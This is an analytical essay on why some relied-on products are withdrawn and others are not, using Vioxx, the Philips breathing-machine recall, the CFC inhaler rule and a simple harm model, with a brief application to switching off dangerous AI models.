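# Substitutes and the withdrawal of products people rely on, from medicines to AI models

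## The claim and its two main cases, Vioxx and the Philips breathing machines

A withdrawal takes a product out of use because of a fault or a danger. Most withdrawals, such as those of a batch of food or one model of toaster, trouble few people. It is harder to withdraw a relied-on product, meaning one whose sudden absence would harm its users or seriously disrupt their lives. Taking away a medicine or a breathing machine removes one danger but can create another. Some relied-on products stay on the market after their dangers become known, and people have long disagreed about why these stay while others are withdrawn.

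A common claim is that the ease of withdrawing a product depends on substitutes. A substitute is, roughly, anything else that does the product's job well enough for a given user and is available in time and in sufficient quantity. According to this claim, withdrawal is easy when users have a substitute, but otherwise somebody resists it or weakens it, for instance by exempting some users, spreading the change over years, or leaving each user to decide. The usual examples are Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker pulled from sale worldwide in a single day in 2004, and the breathing machines that Philips recalled in 2021, some of which stayed in use while their owners waited for a replacement.

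Either the maker or a public authority can start a withdrawal. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and it usually begins by asking the maker to withdraw the product. When FDA officials wanted another painkiller, Pfizer's Bextra, off the market in 2005, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, advised the agency to request a voluntary withdrawal and to open formal proceedings only if Pfizer refused. Those proceedings start with the offer of a hearing. For devices, the FDA can also order a company to notify users and can propose an order for repair, replacement or refund. Merck and Philips both acted before anyone compelled them to.

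People who worry about dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question about AI models. If a widely used model turns out to be dangerous, the simplest remedy is to switch it off. A company or government can do that without serious disruption only while the people who rely on the model have an alternative, such as a rival model or staff who can still do the work themselves. As firms build their work around one system and let other ways of doing it lapse, switching it off becomes more disruptive, and at some point nobody may be willing to do it. Medicine is a reasonable place to look for evidence, because prescriptions and device recalls leave records that researchers can count.

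### Vioxx: the danger and the decision

Vioxx, the brand name of rofecoxib, was a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. Older NSAIDs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1, which helps protect the stomach lining, can cause bleeding in the stomach and gut. The economist Garthwaite, in *The Economic Benefits of Pharmaceutical Innovations*, cites an estimate of 16,500 deaths a year from such complications. Vioxx was one of a new group of NSAIDs, the COX-2 inhibitors, which have little effect on COX-1 and so are less likely to cause this bleeding. As a painkiller, it was much like the older drugs, according to Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013) in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*.

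The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. The first warning came in March 2000, when Merck released the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer stomach ulcers and less bleeding, but more heart attacks. Jenkins and Seligman put the hazard ratio at about two, which means that deaths, heart attacks and strokes, taken together, occurred at roughly twice the rate in the Vioxx group. Because the trial had no placebo group, the result might mean that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it, and many scientists at the time preferred the second explanation. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), the agency received the trial in June 2000 and took it to an advisory committee in February 2001, and the new safety information was added to the drug's label in April 2002.

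The APPROVe trial settled most of the doubt about Vioxx's risks. It enrolled 2,600 patients with a history of benign growths in the bowel and gave them either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for up to three years. Serious heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common on Vioxx, and the excess appeared after 18 months of treatment. Merck stopped the trial and, on September 30, 2004, announced an immediate worldwide withdrawal. The company made this decision without input from the FDA.

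Michigan Public (2004), citing Merck, reported that Vioxx had 2 million current users worldwide and that more than 84 million people had taken it at some time. Garthwaite puts the number of Americans taking it when it was withdrawn at 1.3 million. Michigan Public's *Data* (2006), a later radio report, gave an estimate of 20 million Americans who had ever taken it and said new data showed a raised risk even after short use. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham, an FDA scientist, applied the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe to American use and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases of serious heart disease. He estimated that 30 to 40 percent of those patients probably died.

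The main support for treating Vioxx as a case about substitutes is Merck's own press release. Merck (2004) said it believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but chose not to "given the availability of alternative therapies, and the questions raised by the data". A press release is weak evidence of motive, particularly from a company that could expect lawsuits. Still, Merck had little reason to invent the point about alternatives, and they did exist. The same day, the FDA listed similar drugs that patients could discuss with a doctor, including ibuprofen, naproxen and the two other COX-2 inhibitors on sale, Celebrex and Bextra.

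The decision was also expensive for Merck. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, and the company expected to lose $700 million to $750 million of sales in the last quarter of 2004. PBS NewsHour's *Merck Pulls Pain Medication Vioxx From Market* (2004) reported that the fall in the share price that morning wiped about $26 billion off Merck's market value. Substitutes may have made the withdrawal easy for patients and doctors, but Merck still took a heavy loss.

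The dates count against a simple version of the claim. Naproxen, ibuprofen and Celebrex were all on sale in March 2000 and still on sale in April 2002, when the heart attacks in VIGOR led to a change in Vioxx's label rather than its withdrawal. VIGOR had even compared Vioxx directly with naproxen. The evidence changed in 2004, when a comparison with placebo removed the explanation that naproxen was protecting the heart. The substitutes probably made withdrawal acceptable once Merck had that result, but they had not been enough to bring it about in the four and a half years before.

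Experts remained divided over Vioxx after its withdrawal. In February 2005 the FDA asked two advisory committees, meeting jointly with 32 voting members, whether the balance of risk and benefit supported selling each of the three COX-2 inhibitors. Jenkins and Seligman write only that the members "narrowly voted" in favor of Vioxx. The count was 17 to 15, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*. CJR reported that the ten advisers with ties to drug companies voted 9 to 1 for the drug's return. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against Vioxx. The panel's chairman, Alastair Wood, complained that the press had made too much of the result. He pointed out that almost half of the panel had wanted two of the drugs gone, according to Lenzer (2005) in *FDA advisers warn*.

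Many of the patients who spoke at the same meeting testified that COX-2 inhibitors were the only drugs that controlled their pain, according to the summary *Open Public Hearing* (2005). Jenkins and Seligman found no controlled trials that tested whether some patients do better on one NSAID than on another. They still accepted the widespread belief that patients differ in this way as part of their reason for keeping a range of drugs on sale, but Merck did not bring Vioxx back.

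### What Vioxx users did next

Several groups of researchers have studied which alternatives patients actually took after Vioxx was withdrawn. Their results agree that use of older NSAIDs rose considerably, use of the remaining COX-2 inhibitors rose little or fell, and a sizable group of patients ended up with no prescribed painkiller of the usual kinds.

Collins and colleagues began with Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans on low incomes. They collected data on about 115 million prescriptions from 2001 to 2005 in four classes: COX-2 inhibitors, older NSAIDs, salicylates (aspirin and its relatives) and other analgesics, which relieve pain but not inflammation. For each class, they estimated how much the number of prescriptions in a state changed from its earlier trend after the withdrawal, allowing for differences between states, the season and the makeup of the Medicaid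 population. Prescriptions for COX-2 inhibitors fell by about 27 percent, while those for older NSAIDs rose by almost 9 percent and those for other analgesics by about 16 percent. Of the two COX-2 inhibitors still on the market, Celebrex rose by about 16 percent and Bextra fell by 52 percent.

Those percentages have different bases, so they do not show how much of the gap the other drugs filled, but the yearly totals give a rough idea. Medicaid paid for 6.9 million COX-2 prescriptions in 2004 and 2.5 million in 2005, a loss of 4.4 million. Over the same year, older NSAIDs gained 2.2 million prescriptions and other analgesics gained 0.5 million. Together they replaced about six in ten of the lost prescriptions, and older NSAIDs alone replaced about half. Even this may overstate the substitution, because prescriptions for older NSAIDs had been growing every year anyway. However, part of the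 loss was due to events in April 2005, when Pfizer withdrew Bextra and the FDA called for stronger warnings on the rest of the family.

Drug plans in Ontario and Quebec recorded much the same pattern. Monthly claims for all NSAIDs, including COX-2 inhibitors, fell from 622,347 in October 2003 to 500,397 in November 2005, a drop of 19 percent, nearly all of it in the first months after the withdrawal. Claims for the older drugs rose by 32 percent, which offset a little under half of the fall in COX-2 claims. Celebrex claims rose for only one month. Claims for the stomach-protecting drugs that doctors often prescribe alongside older NSAIDs showed no extra rise, but people take those drugs for many other reasons, so a small change could easily go unnoticed.

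To follow individual patients, which prescription totals cannot do, Collins and colleagues used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a national survey that interviews the same American households over two years. They found 206 people who had used Vioxx in 2004 and looked at what they took in 2005. Because many patients stop taking a painkiller in any ordinary year, the researchers made the same comparison for 288 people who had used Vioxx in 2002.

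| Drug reported in the following year | Vioxx users of 2002, in 2003 | Vioxx users of 2004, in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | 35.3% | 0% |
| Any COX-2 inhibitor, including Vioxx | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Older NSAID | 15.7% | 30.4% |
| Other analgesic | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Salicylate | 4.1% | 4.0% |

About three in ten of the people who lost Vioxx took an older NSAID the next year, and one in eight took another COX-2 inhibitor. Not all of them had switched, since 26 percent of the group had already used an older NSAID at some point in 2004. Collins and colleagues add up the four drug classes and conclude that 66 percent of the earlier group, but under 53 percent of the 2004 users, kept taking a drug from at least one class. The true shares are lower, because the sum counts anyone who took drugs from two classes twice. At least 47 percent of the 2004 users therefore reported none of the four classes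 in 2005, against at least 34 percent in the ordinary year. If the double counting was similar in both periods, the withdrawal and the warnings that followed led roughly one user in eight to stop prescribed treatment.

That estimate comes from a small sample, and the survey covers only prescribed medicines, so someone who switched to ibuprofen from the supermarket would appear to have stopped. The change was much larger among users over 65. At least 48 percent of them reported no drug from the four classes in 2005, compared with at least 18 percent in 2003, though the 2005 figure comes from only 64 people. Ordinary NSAIDs were the most obvious substitute but the least suitable one for older patients, who face the greatest danger of bleeding from them.

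Insurance claims suggest that patients and doctors considered heart risk when deciding whether to replace Vioxx. Thiebaud, Patel and Nichol, in *Impact of Rofecoxib Withdrawal on Cyclooxygenase-2 Utilization among Patients*, used a pharmacy database to follow 32,898 people who had filled a prescription for a COX-2 inhibitor in the six months before the withdrawal, and compared them with 37,930 people from a year earlier. They judged each patient's heart risk from the other medicines the patient took. Former Vioxx users without signs of heart risk cut their supply of COX-2 inhibitors by 47.5 percent, and those with three or more signs cut it by 64.8 percent, so Celebrex and Bextra replaced around half of the lost Vioxx for the healthier patients and about a third for those most at risk.

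Patients who had never taken Vioxx also cut back. Celebrex and Bextra users without signs of heart risk reduced their supply by 16 to 23 percent, and those with three or more signs reduced it by 56 percent. A lack of substitutes cannot explain these reductions, because both drugs were still in the pharmacies. Some patients stopped because they had become afraid of the whole class of drugs. Their fear turned out to have a basis, since the FDA later attributed a heart risk to related painkillers as well. Some Vioxx users presumably stopped out of the same fear, so the share who stopped does not reliably measure how many had nothing to switch to.

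Garthwaite used the same household survey to estimate how the withdrawal affected employment. He followed 2,725 people aged 55 to 75 through 2004 and 2005 and compared those with joint conditions, who were the main users of COX-2 inhibitors, with those without. Employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before September 2004. Afterwards, employment among people with joint conditions fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to the others, while the share of them taking any COX-2 inhibitor fell by 10.2 points. He divided the fall in employment by the fall in drug use to get his main estimate, which is that losing the drug lowered a person's chance of working by about 22 points.

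The division is sound only if the withdrawal affected work through drug use alone, and if the two groups would otherwise have kept moving together. Garthwaite found no similar fall among people with heart or lung conditions, which gives these assumptions some support. The estimate is still imprecise. He puts lost wages in the first year at $19 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $521 million to $38 billion. We can be more confident that some people left work than about how many did. Some may only have retired a little earlier than planned. Garthwaite also does not weigh the lost wages against the heart attacks that the withdrawal prevented.

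He found no loss of employment after the 2002 label change, although use of Vioxx fell then too. He suggests that the people who gave up the drug after the warning did not need it to keep working. If so, the remaining users by late 2004 included many for whom no substitute worked as well, and the complete withdrawal took the drug away from them too.

Among workers in Norway with joint pain, the withdrawal of Vioxx raised days of sickness absence by 12 to 16 percent and the probability of receiving disability benefits by 6 to 15 percent, according to the University of Georgia's *Workers fare worse when popular medications leave the market*. Kellogg Insight's *Balancing Medical Risks with Financial Needs* (2010) reports that in a 2006 survey of elderly arthritis sufferers, 18 percent said they would still take Vioxx if they could, even though they overestimated its heart risk.

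Vioxx is therefore a less clear example than its reputation suggests. There were many alternative drugs, but coverage (the share of users for whom a substitute is available) was high rather than complete, and it was lowest among people with fragile stomachs and people whose pain responded to nothing else. The withdrawal still went through quickly. The patients who lost most were a minority spread across the country, and the drug had been gone for more than four months by the time they could tell the FDA's advisers about their loss.

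### The Philips recall

The Philips machines fall into two groups. CPAP and BiPAP machines are the standard treatment for sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They push air through a mask to keep the airway open. Ventilators support people who cannot breathe adequately by themselves, and some patients need one to stay alive. Philips had lined many models of both kinds with polyurethane foam to dampen noise and vibration. The foam could break down, and users could then inhale or swallow black particles or invisible chemicals.

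Philips recalled the machines in June 2021. The recall covered 15 million devices worldwide, according to the FDA (2024). The agency placed the recall in its most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

When it announced the recall, Philips told sleep apnea patients to stop using their devices and talk to a doctor about other treatment. It told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop or change their therapy before consulting a doctor. This was close to an exemption for ventilator patients, because losing ventilation could kill them at once, while the foam might harm them over months or years. In November 2021 Philips softened its advice to sleep apnea patients as well, telling them to consult a doctor first and consider whether the benefit of continuing outweighed the risk. The foam was no safer by then, but patients had found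 out how hard it was to get another machine.

Philips had promised to replace or repair the machines, and in September 2021 it said it intended to finish within about 12 months, but it took far longer. In April 2023 the FDA corrected a figure on the company's website, which gave 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits". The total included kits that Philips had sent to its own repair centers, and considerably fewer machines had been shipped to American consumers. In April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree, a binding settlement that requires Philips to carry out a plan to give affected patients a new machine, a repaired machine or, for some models, a partial refund.

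Because there were too few machines, the order in which patients received them became a medical question. The FDA discussed it with doctors, sleep medicine specialists and patient groups, and reported their concerns to Philips in March 2022. The agency warned that for some patients, stopping "without an adequate alternative may involve significant risks". If Philips served people in order of registration, someone with mild apnea who had registered early would receive a machine before someone with severe disease who had registered late. Philips let patients enter further information on its website so that it could put more urgent cases first. The withdrawal of Vioxx did not raise a comparable problem because nobody had to ration naproxen.

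The FDA also keeps a list of devices in short supply. It added the product categories that include CPAP and BiPAP machines on September 10, 2021, and removed them on July 14, 2023, so the official shortage lasted 22 months. Two other ventilation categories stayed on the list until October 19, 2023. Rival manufacturers, which had worked with the FDA to increase supply, provided part of the relief.

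Those rivals existed in 2021 and made machines that would have suited most sleep apnea patients, but they lacked the spare capacity to meet extra demand at once. The recall came during a worldwide shortage of semiconductor chips, and ResMed, the largest competitor, could not get enough components to build all the machines that customers wanted. Demand had risen among both newly diagnosed patients who would otherwise have received a Philips machine and existing owners who did not want to wait for a repair. Philips could add little to the supply because it was using its own production to replace recalled devices. Substitute painkillers were much easier to supply. Most older NSAIDs were generic drugs that had been on sale for years, and American and Canadian pharmacies handled a large rise in prescriptions for them within months.

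The repaired machines were also imperfect substitutes. Philips replaced the polyurethane foam with silicone foam, and in November 2022 it told the FDA that the new foam could come loose in some reworked ventilators and block the air inlet. Some reworked sleep apnea machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could cause them to deliver another patient's settings or no therapy at all.

### Reading the two cases together

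At first sight the two cases fit the claim well. Vioxx left pharmacies at once, and most of its users could get another painkiller the same week. Philips announced its recall just as firmly, but it became a repair program that lasted for years, while patients waited for replacements and the advice shifted toward continued use. The recall also shows that a substitute does little for the people who need it if it is listed for sale but unavailable. A count of competing brands in early 2021 would have suggested that sleep apnea patients had plenty of alternatives.

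The best evidence for the claim may be the difference in advice within the Philips recall. The ventilators and sleep apnea machines had the same maker, foam, regulator and recall date, but ventilator patients, who could least do without their machines, received the more permissive advice. That difference could follow from the harm of stopping treatment as much as from the lack of a substitute. Ventilator patients had few alternatives at short notice, but they also risked dying quickly if treatment stopped, whereas a person with sleep apnea can usually get through some nights without a machine.

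Comparing Vioxx with Philips makes the effect of substitutes much harder to isolate, because the cases differ in so many other ways. Merck couldn't repair a pill that damages the heart, but Philips could replace the foam in its machines, so it would have had a reason to run a slow repair program even if its rivals had had plenty of machines in stock. The evidence that Vioxx was dangerous came from randomized trials, whereas Philips and the FDA were still testing foam long after the recall began. Philips also acted during a pandemic and a chip shortage, while Merck withdrew Vioxx in an ordinary year for drug supply. Any of these differences could have made the 2004 withdrawal fast and the 2021 one slow.

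The choice of cases is also a problem. People cite these two because they fit the claim, but a pair with opposite outcomes will fit almost any rule that separates them, including the rule that drugs leave the market and devices stay. A proper test needs cases that could contradict the claim, namely products that an authority withdrew although users had nothing else, and products that stayed on sale although there were many alternatives. From March 2000 to September 2004, Vioxx itself stayed on sale despite having alternatives.

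## What counts as a substitute

The word "substitute" needs a fixed meaning before anyone can test the claim against other withdrawals. If the meaning is loose, the claim's defenders can make it fit any case by choosing a definition after they learn the outcome. For example, they could say that sleep apnea patients had substitutes in 2021, because rival firms made suitable machines, or that the patients had none, because those firms could not make enough.

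For a given user, a substitute for a withdrawn product has to pass five tests:

1. It does the job well enough for that user.
2. There is enough of it for everyone who has to change over.
3. It arrives before going without causes serious harm.
4. The user may lawfully use it, and can afford and operate it.
5. It lacks the fault that led to the withdrawal.

Arguments about substitutes often consider only whether a substitute does the same job. The other conditions are easier to overlook, and quantity is the easiest to misjudge because it depends on how many users need to switch at once. If suppliers can serve only 60 percent of users, the rest will have no substitute, even though any one user could switch alone. The same shortage would occur if users of a withdrawn AI model turned to a rival provider without spare computing capacity.

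Whether a replacement arrives in time depends on how long the user can wait as well as how quickly the supplier can deliver. A replacement that takes a month to arrive is a substitute only if the user can manage for that month. The user must also be able to get permission to use the replacement and be able to afford it. A prescription drug doesn't help someone who has no doctor to prescribe it, or someone who can't pay for it.

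A product can therefore have substitutes for most of its users and none for the rest, as Vioxx did. Small gaps can also add up. Suppose each of the five tests alone rules out 5 percent of users. The substitute then works for 95 percent of users if every test rules out the same people, about 77 percent (0.95⁵) if the failures are independent, and 75 percent if each test rules out different people.

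### How economists measure substitution

Economists have two standard measures of how closely one product replaces another. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in sales of product B when the price of product A rises by 1 percent. The diversion ratio is a share of people:

diversion ratio from A to B = users who switch from A to B ÷ all users who leave A

Cross-price elasticities and diversion ratios can rank substitutes differently. In *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, Conlon and Mortimer (2021) compare a product with a cross-price elasticity of 0.03 and 10 percent of the market with one that has an elasticity of 0.01 and 35 percent of the market. The second product gains more customers because its smaller percentage increase applies to a much larger base. Competition authorities rely on diversion ratios when they review mergers. If many of the customers who leave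 product A go to product B, a firm that owns both can raise the price of A and keep much of the business.

Both measures normally describe the effect of a small price rise, not a withdrawal. Conlon and Mortimer show that a price rise reveals the second choices only of the people who leave because of it, whereas a removal forces every user to choose again. Suppose a product has 1,000 users. A small price rise drives away the 50 who find it easiest to leave, and 45 of them go to a rival, so the diversion ratio for the price rise is 90 percent. If the product disappears, the other 950 have to leave as well. If the rival suits only 570 of them, it will take 615 of the original 1,000, or about 62 percent.

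The error can also go the other way. In a well-known set of data on car sales, about 30 percent fewer buyers leave the market when a model is removed than a small price rise would suggest. Presumably the buyers who care most about price are also the most willing to go without a new car, while the others choose a different one. Garthwaite's employment results for Vioxx suggest that the invented example may be closer to the truth for medicines.

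The Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers in Britain, usually asks shoppers where they would go if a store closed, which is closer to a withdrawal than a price rise is. It prefers this question partly because too few people say they would switch over a price rise to give a reliable estimate. But each shopper answers as if the other store will have enough stock, which may not be true if everyone switches at once.

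Researchers can also study products that were actually removed from sale. Mummalaneni and Zhang, in *Using Diversion Ratios as a Measure of Brand Performance*, examined roughly 50,000 occasions between 2001 and 2011 on which an American grocery store stopped carrying a particular peanut butter. They measured how much of the lost demand stayed with the same brand. The share was lower in larger stores and in those with more competing brands, so the substitutes for the same product depended on where the customer shopped. Mummalaneni and Zhang warn against using their estimates to predict the effects of future removals, since brands and retailers had chosen which products to drop. Losing one peanut butter among many is also a poor guide to losing a medicine.

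Sales data also show only what people chose, not whether it worked, and no change in method can fix this. A patient who switches to a useless drug still counts as diverted. Measuring coverage therefore requires facts about users and supplies as well as sales.

### A legal test: the inhaler rule

American law has an unusually explicit test of whether a substitute is good enough. It concerns metered-dose inhalers, pressurized devices that spray a measured dose of a drug into the mouth. For decades their propellant was a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC). CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

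In 1978 the FDA banned CFC propellants in the products it regulates but exempted a short list of "essential" uses, including asthma inhalers. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty that protects the ozone layer, later included a similar exemption. A use is essential under the treaty only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no feasible, acceptable alternative is available. The FDA did not add a procedure for removing uses from its own list until 2002.

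The rule, 21 CFR 2.125 (eCFR, *Use of ozone-depleting substances in foods, drugs, devices, or cosmetics*), sets out several ways to end an exemption, the most detailed of which has four conditions. The FDA applied these conditions to albuterol, a drug that opens the airways during an asthma attack, in *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005). Because several companies held approvals for CFC albuterol inhalers, the rule required at least two alternatives instead of one. Both candidates used a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA) propellant, which does not harm ozone.

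| Condition | What the FDA found for albuterol |
|---|---|
| Two products with the same active drug, taken the same way for the same illness, and about as convenient | Proventil HFA, on sale since 1996, and Ventolin HFA, on sale since 2002 |
| Enough supply and production capacity, now or in the future, to meet patients' needs | Two makers expected to produce 30 million inhalers a year each, for a market of about 50 million |
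| Adequate data on American patients' use of the products after approval | Both had been on sale for more than three years |
| Adequate service for patients who medically need the old product | Yes, despite a much higher price |

These conditions match the five tests fairly closely. The alternatives had to be free of ozone-depleting substances, so they could not have the original fault. The rule adds a requirement for evidence, because a new product may have faults that nobody has found yet. For this reason the FDA refused to count a third HFA inhaler, from IVAX, which had been on sale for only about four months.

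It was harder to establish that there would be enough supply. At a hearing in June 2004, GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Ventolin HFA, reported that it was producing about 300,000 of the inhalers a year at a plant with equipment for 15 million. It needed 6 to 12 months to hire staff and rearrange the plant before it could use that equipment fully, and longer to install more. The makers of the substitutes later promised enough inhalers by the end of 2005 and asked for the ban to begin then. They had a commercial interest in an early date because the ban would remove their cheap competitors.

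The FDA noted that they had supplied no construction schedules or training plans, and it set the date at December 31, 2008. The agency estimated that the three extra years would add about 3,600 metric tons of CFC emissions. Dooley (2006) reported in *The Beat* that, despite the extra time, some manufacturers had already stopped making CFC inhalers in 2006 while the new ones were still scarce, and drugstores were beginning to run short.

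The requirement for two alternatives mattered because two substitutes can cover more people than either could alone, if different people have trouble with each. Proventil HFA contains a little alcohol, and one man told the FDA that it had made his heart race. The agency considered such reactions extremely rare and pointed out that Ventolin HFA contains no alcohol.

The main objection was price. In early 2004 a generic CFC inhaler cost about $13.50 on average and an HFA inhaler about $39.50, and patents would keep cheaper generic versions of the HFA inhalers off the market for years. Several critics asked the FDA to wait for those generics. The agency replied that the higher price would not stop patients from getting treatment, and it counted on the manufacturers' free samples, coupons and assistance programs to help those on low incomes.

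The FDA based its forecast on price elasticity, assuming that each 10 percent increase in price would cut use by 0.5 to 1.5 percent. It estimated that uninsured patients bought 5 to 7 million generic inhalers a year and would face a price increase of 130 to 140 percent. At the upper elasticity, a 130 percent increase would reduce sales of 6 million inhalers by about 1.2 million a year. After allowing for free samples and coupons, the agency predicted a fall of 300,000 to 900,000, or no more than about 2 percent of the market. It acknowledged that the elasticities came from relatively small price changes and might not apply to such a large one. The same problem arises whenever someone uses people's responses to small changes to predict what they will do when a product is withdrawn.

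The forecast was reasonably accurate for insured patients. Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study of more than 140,000 asthma patients in 77 private health plans. Their average payment for an inhaler prescription nearly doubled, rising by $10. Inhaler use declined slightly, and hospital admissions did not rise. The researchers estimated that an extra $10 per prescription lowered use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. HealthDay's *Chlorofluorocarbon Ban Tied to Sharp Rise in Inhaler Cost* (2015) gives the average payment as $13.60 in 2004 and $25 just after the ban.

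A smaller comparison found no fall among children. Galbraith, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs*, compared two health plans that charged families more for the new inhalers with two that did not. Families paid $6.11 more a month for each child using albuterol in the plans that raised charges and $0.36 more in the others, but children's use of the drug changed by about the same amount in both groups.

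Neither study included people without insurance, who faced the largest price increases and were the critics' main concern. The FDA's finding that patients would be "adequately served" is therefore well supported for insured patients, who had the least trouble paying, but largely untested for uninsured patients.

Another inhaler, Primatene Mist, lost its exemption under rules that did not require an actual replacement. It contained epinephrine and was sold without a prescription. The FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Epinephrine)* (2008) applied three different conditions, all of which the product had to meet to stay on the list. One was that substantial technical barriers prevented a CFC-free version. The FDA found no such barriers and ended the exemption from December 31, 2011. But a product that could be made is not a substitute until someone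 makes it. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, wrote that the company did not want to reformulate Primatene Mist and that its withdrawal left no inhaler on sale without a prescription. Albuterol also opened the airways, but people had to see a doctor to get it.

Seven more inhaler products lost their exemptions between June 2010 and December 2013, according to Congress's auditing office (GAO 2010). By July 2026 the only use left on the list was a type of anesthetic spray. The law also left no room for individual cases. When a speaker at the 2004 hearing suggested keeping some CFC albuterol inhalers for an emergency, the FDA answered that under the Clean Air Act a use is either essential or not.

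### Weighing the harm of withdrawal

A simple calculation can show how coverage affects the case for withdrawal, and why exemptions are attractive where the law permits them. Suppose that, for the average user, continued use of the product causes an expected harm h. A user who changes to a substitute bears the substitute's own expected harm, k, and the switching cost, w. A user who has no substitute bears the loss from going without, g. If c is the coverage, withdrawal does less harm than leaving the product in use when

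h > c(k + w) + (1 − c)g

Let h be 10, k be 2, w be 1 and g be 40. These numbers are illustrative, and the units could be days of illness or thousands of dollars. With coverage of 0.9, the harm from withdrawal is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 40, or 6.7 per user, which is less than the 10 from keeping the dangerous product. With coverage of 0.6, it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 40, or 17.8, which is more. The harms are equal when c is 30/37, or about 0.81, so in this example the 77 percent coverage that five small, independent gaps produced would be too low.

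The break-even point depends heavily on what happens to people who go without. If g were 15 instead of 40, withdrawal would do more good than harm at any coverage above about 0.42. If g were 100, coverage would have to exceed about 0.93. When going without a product can kill, the harm to even a small uncovered group can outweigh the benefit to everyone else. If the substitute has the same fault and k is as large as h, withdrawal does no net good at any coverage.

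An exemption changes the result because users without a suitable substitute can keep the product, so they bear its harm of 10 instead of the loss of 40.

| Average cost per user | Coverage 0.9 | Coverage 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the product in use | 10 | 10 |
| Withdraw it for everyone | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| Withdraw it, but exempt users who have no substitute | 3.7 | 5.8 |

With 90 percent coverage, the exemption reduces the total harm from 6.7 to 3.7, because the uncovered tenth of users had accounted for 4 of the 6.7. With 60 percent coverage, the exemption makes withdrawal beneficial overall, when it would otherwise do more harm than good. Such an exemption improves on a complete withdrawal whenever going without the product does more harm than using it, which helps explain why exemptions are common.

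In practice, somebody has to decide who qualifies for the exemption, and people who merely prefer the old product will apply too. Each person who has a substitute but keeps the product adds 7 to the total harm, because keeping it counts as 10 and switching counts as 3. At 90 percent coverage, the exemption would lose its whole advantage only if about 43 percent of all users wrongly kept the product, so it can be worthwhile even with quite poor screening. The calculation assumes that the maker will keep producing for a small fraction of its former market, which it may refuse to do.

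It also treats h as known, although regulators usually have to act on an estimate. Suppose h is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The average is still 10, and at 90 percent coverage withdrawal still looks right. But if h is actually 2, withdrawal does 4.7 more harm per user than it prevents, and if h is 18, it prevents 11.3 more harm per user than it does. An authority that could easily learn the answer within a few months might do better to wait. The harm of the substitute is uncertain too, particularly when few people have used it. Coverage can also rise as suppliers expand, so a withdrawal that would fail this month might succeed in two years, but waiting would mean two more years of harm from the product.

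Harm to other people needs separate treatment. A CFC inhaler did almost no damage to the person using it, so a calculation confined to users would never have supported the ban. The FDA argued that each user would bear all the costs of changing and "virtually none of the benefits", which would be spread across the world and over decades. Adding the harm to others to h could reverse the result, but the agency could not put a value on that harm. Albuterol inhalers produced a small fraction of 1 percent of the world's emissions, and the FDA relied partly on the argument that American delay might encourage other countries to delay. The replacement propellant also harms people who don't use it, since Harvard Medical School notes that it is a powerful greenhouse gas. An exemption is also harder to defend when most of the harm falls on others, because the people who keep the product bear little of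 that harm.

The loss falls unevenly, which an average does not show. In the example with 90 percent coverage, each uncovered user loses 40 and each of the others loses 3. The FDA expected the albuterol ban to raise spending on inhalers by about $1.2 billion a year. It did not count this as a net cost to society, because most of the money would pass from patients and insurers to drug companies. Uninsured patients would still pay about $95 more a year each. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) reports that the journal's editors wrote that companies had used the ban to raise the price of an inhaler from about $13 to more than $50.

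## Do substitutes decide whether a product is withdrawn?

The claim about substitutes depends on three premises:

1. Losing a product costs its users less when they have a substitute.
2. The people who decide on a withdrawal respond to that cost.
3. No other consideration usually outweighs it.

If the first two premises are true and the last is false, substitutes influence withdrawals without deciding them. Many of the cases people cite for the claim show only that a regulator considered the alternatives, and a regulator can do that and still decide on other grounds.

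### Whether a substitute reduces the loss

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews pesticides that may cause cancer or other harm and decides, crop by crop, whether farmers may keep using them. It tries to estimate what growers would lose in the first year after a ban, counting the extra cost of a substitute and the value of any lost harvest. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) studied 245 of these decisions, made between 1975 and 1989. In 35 percent of cases, growers stood to lose almost nothing because they could use another pesticide. The average estimated loss was $9.1 million, and the largest, for the weedkiller alachlor on corn, was $227 million.

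A loss can also be small because the product did little good. Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it runs a further trial to confirm the benefit. The trial did not confirm the benefit, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Makena was the only approved drug for the purpose, according to Nepal News' *FDA forces unproven premature birth drug Makena off market* (2023), and the agency's commissioner called it "tragic" that researchers had not yet found an effective treatment. The maker, Covis, had asked for a phase-out of several months so that women could finish their treatment. The FDA refused, having concluded that the drug had not been shown to help them.

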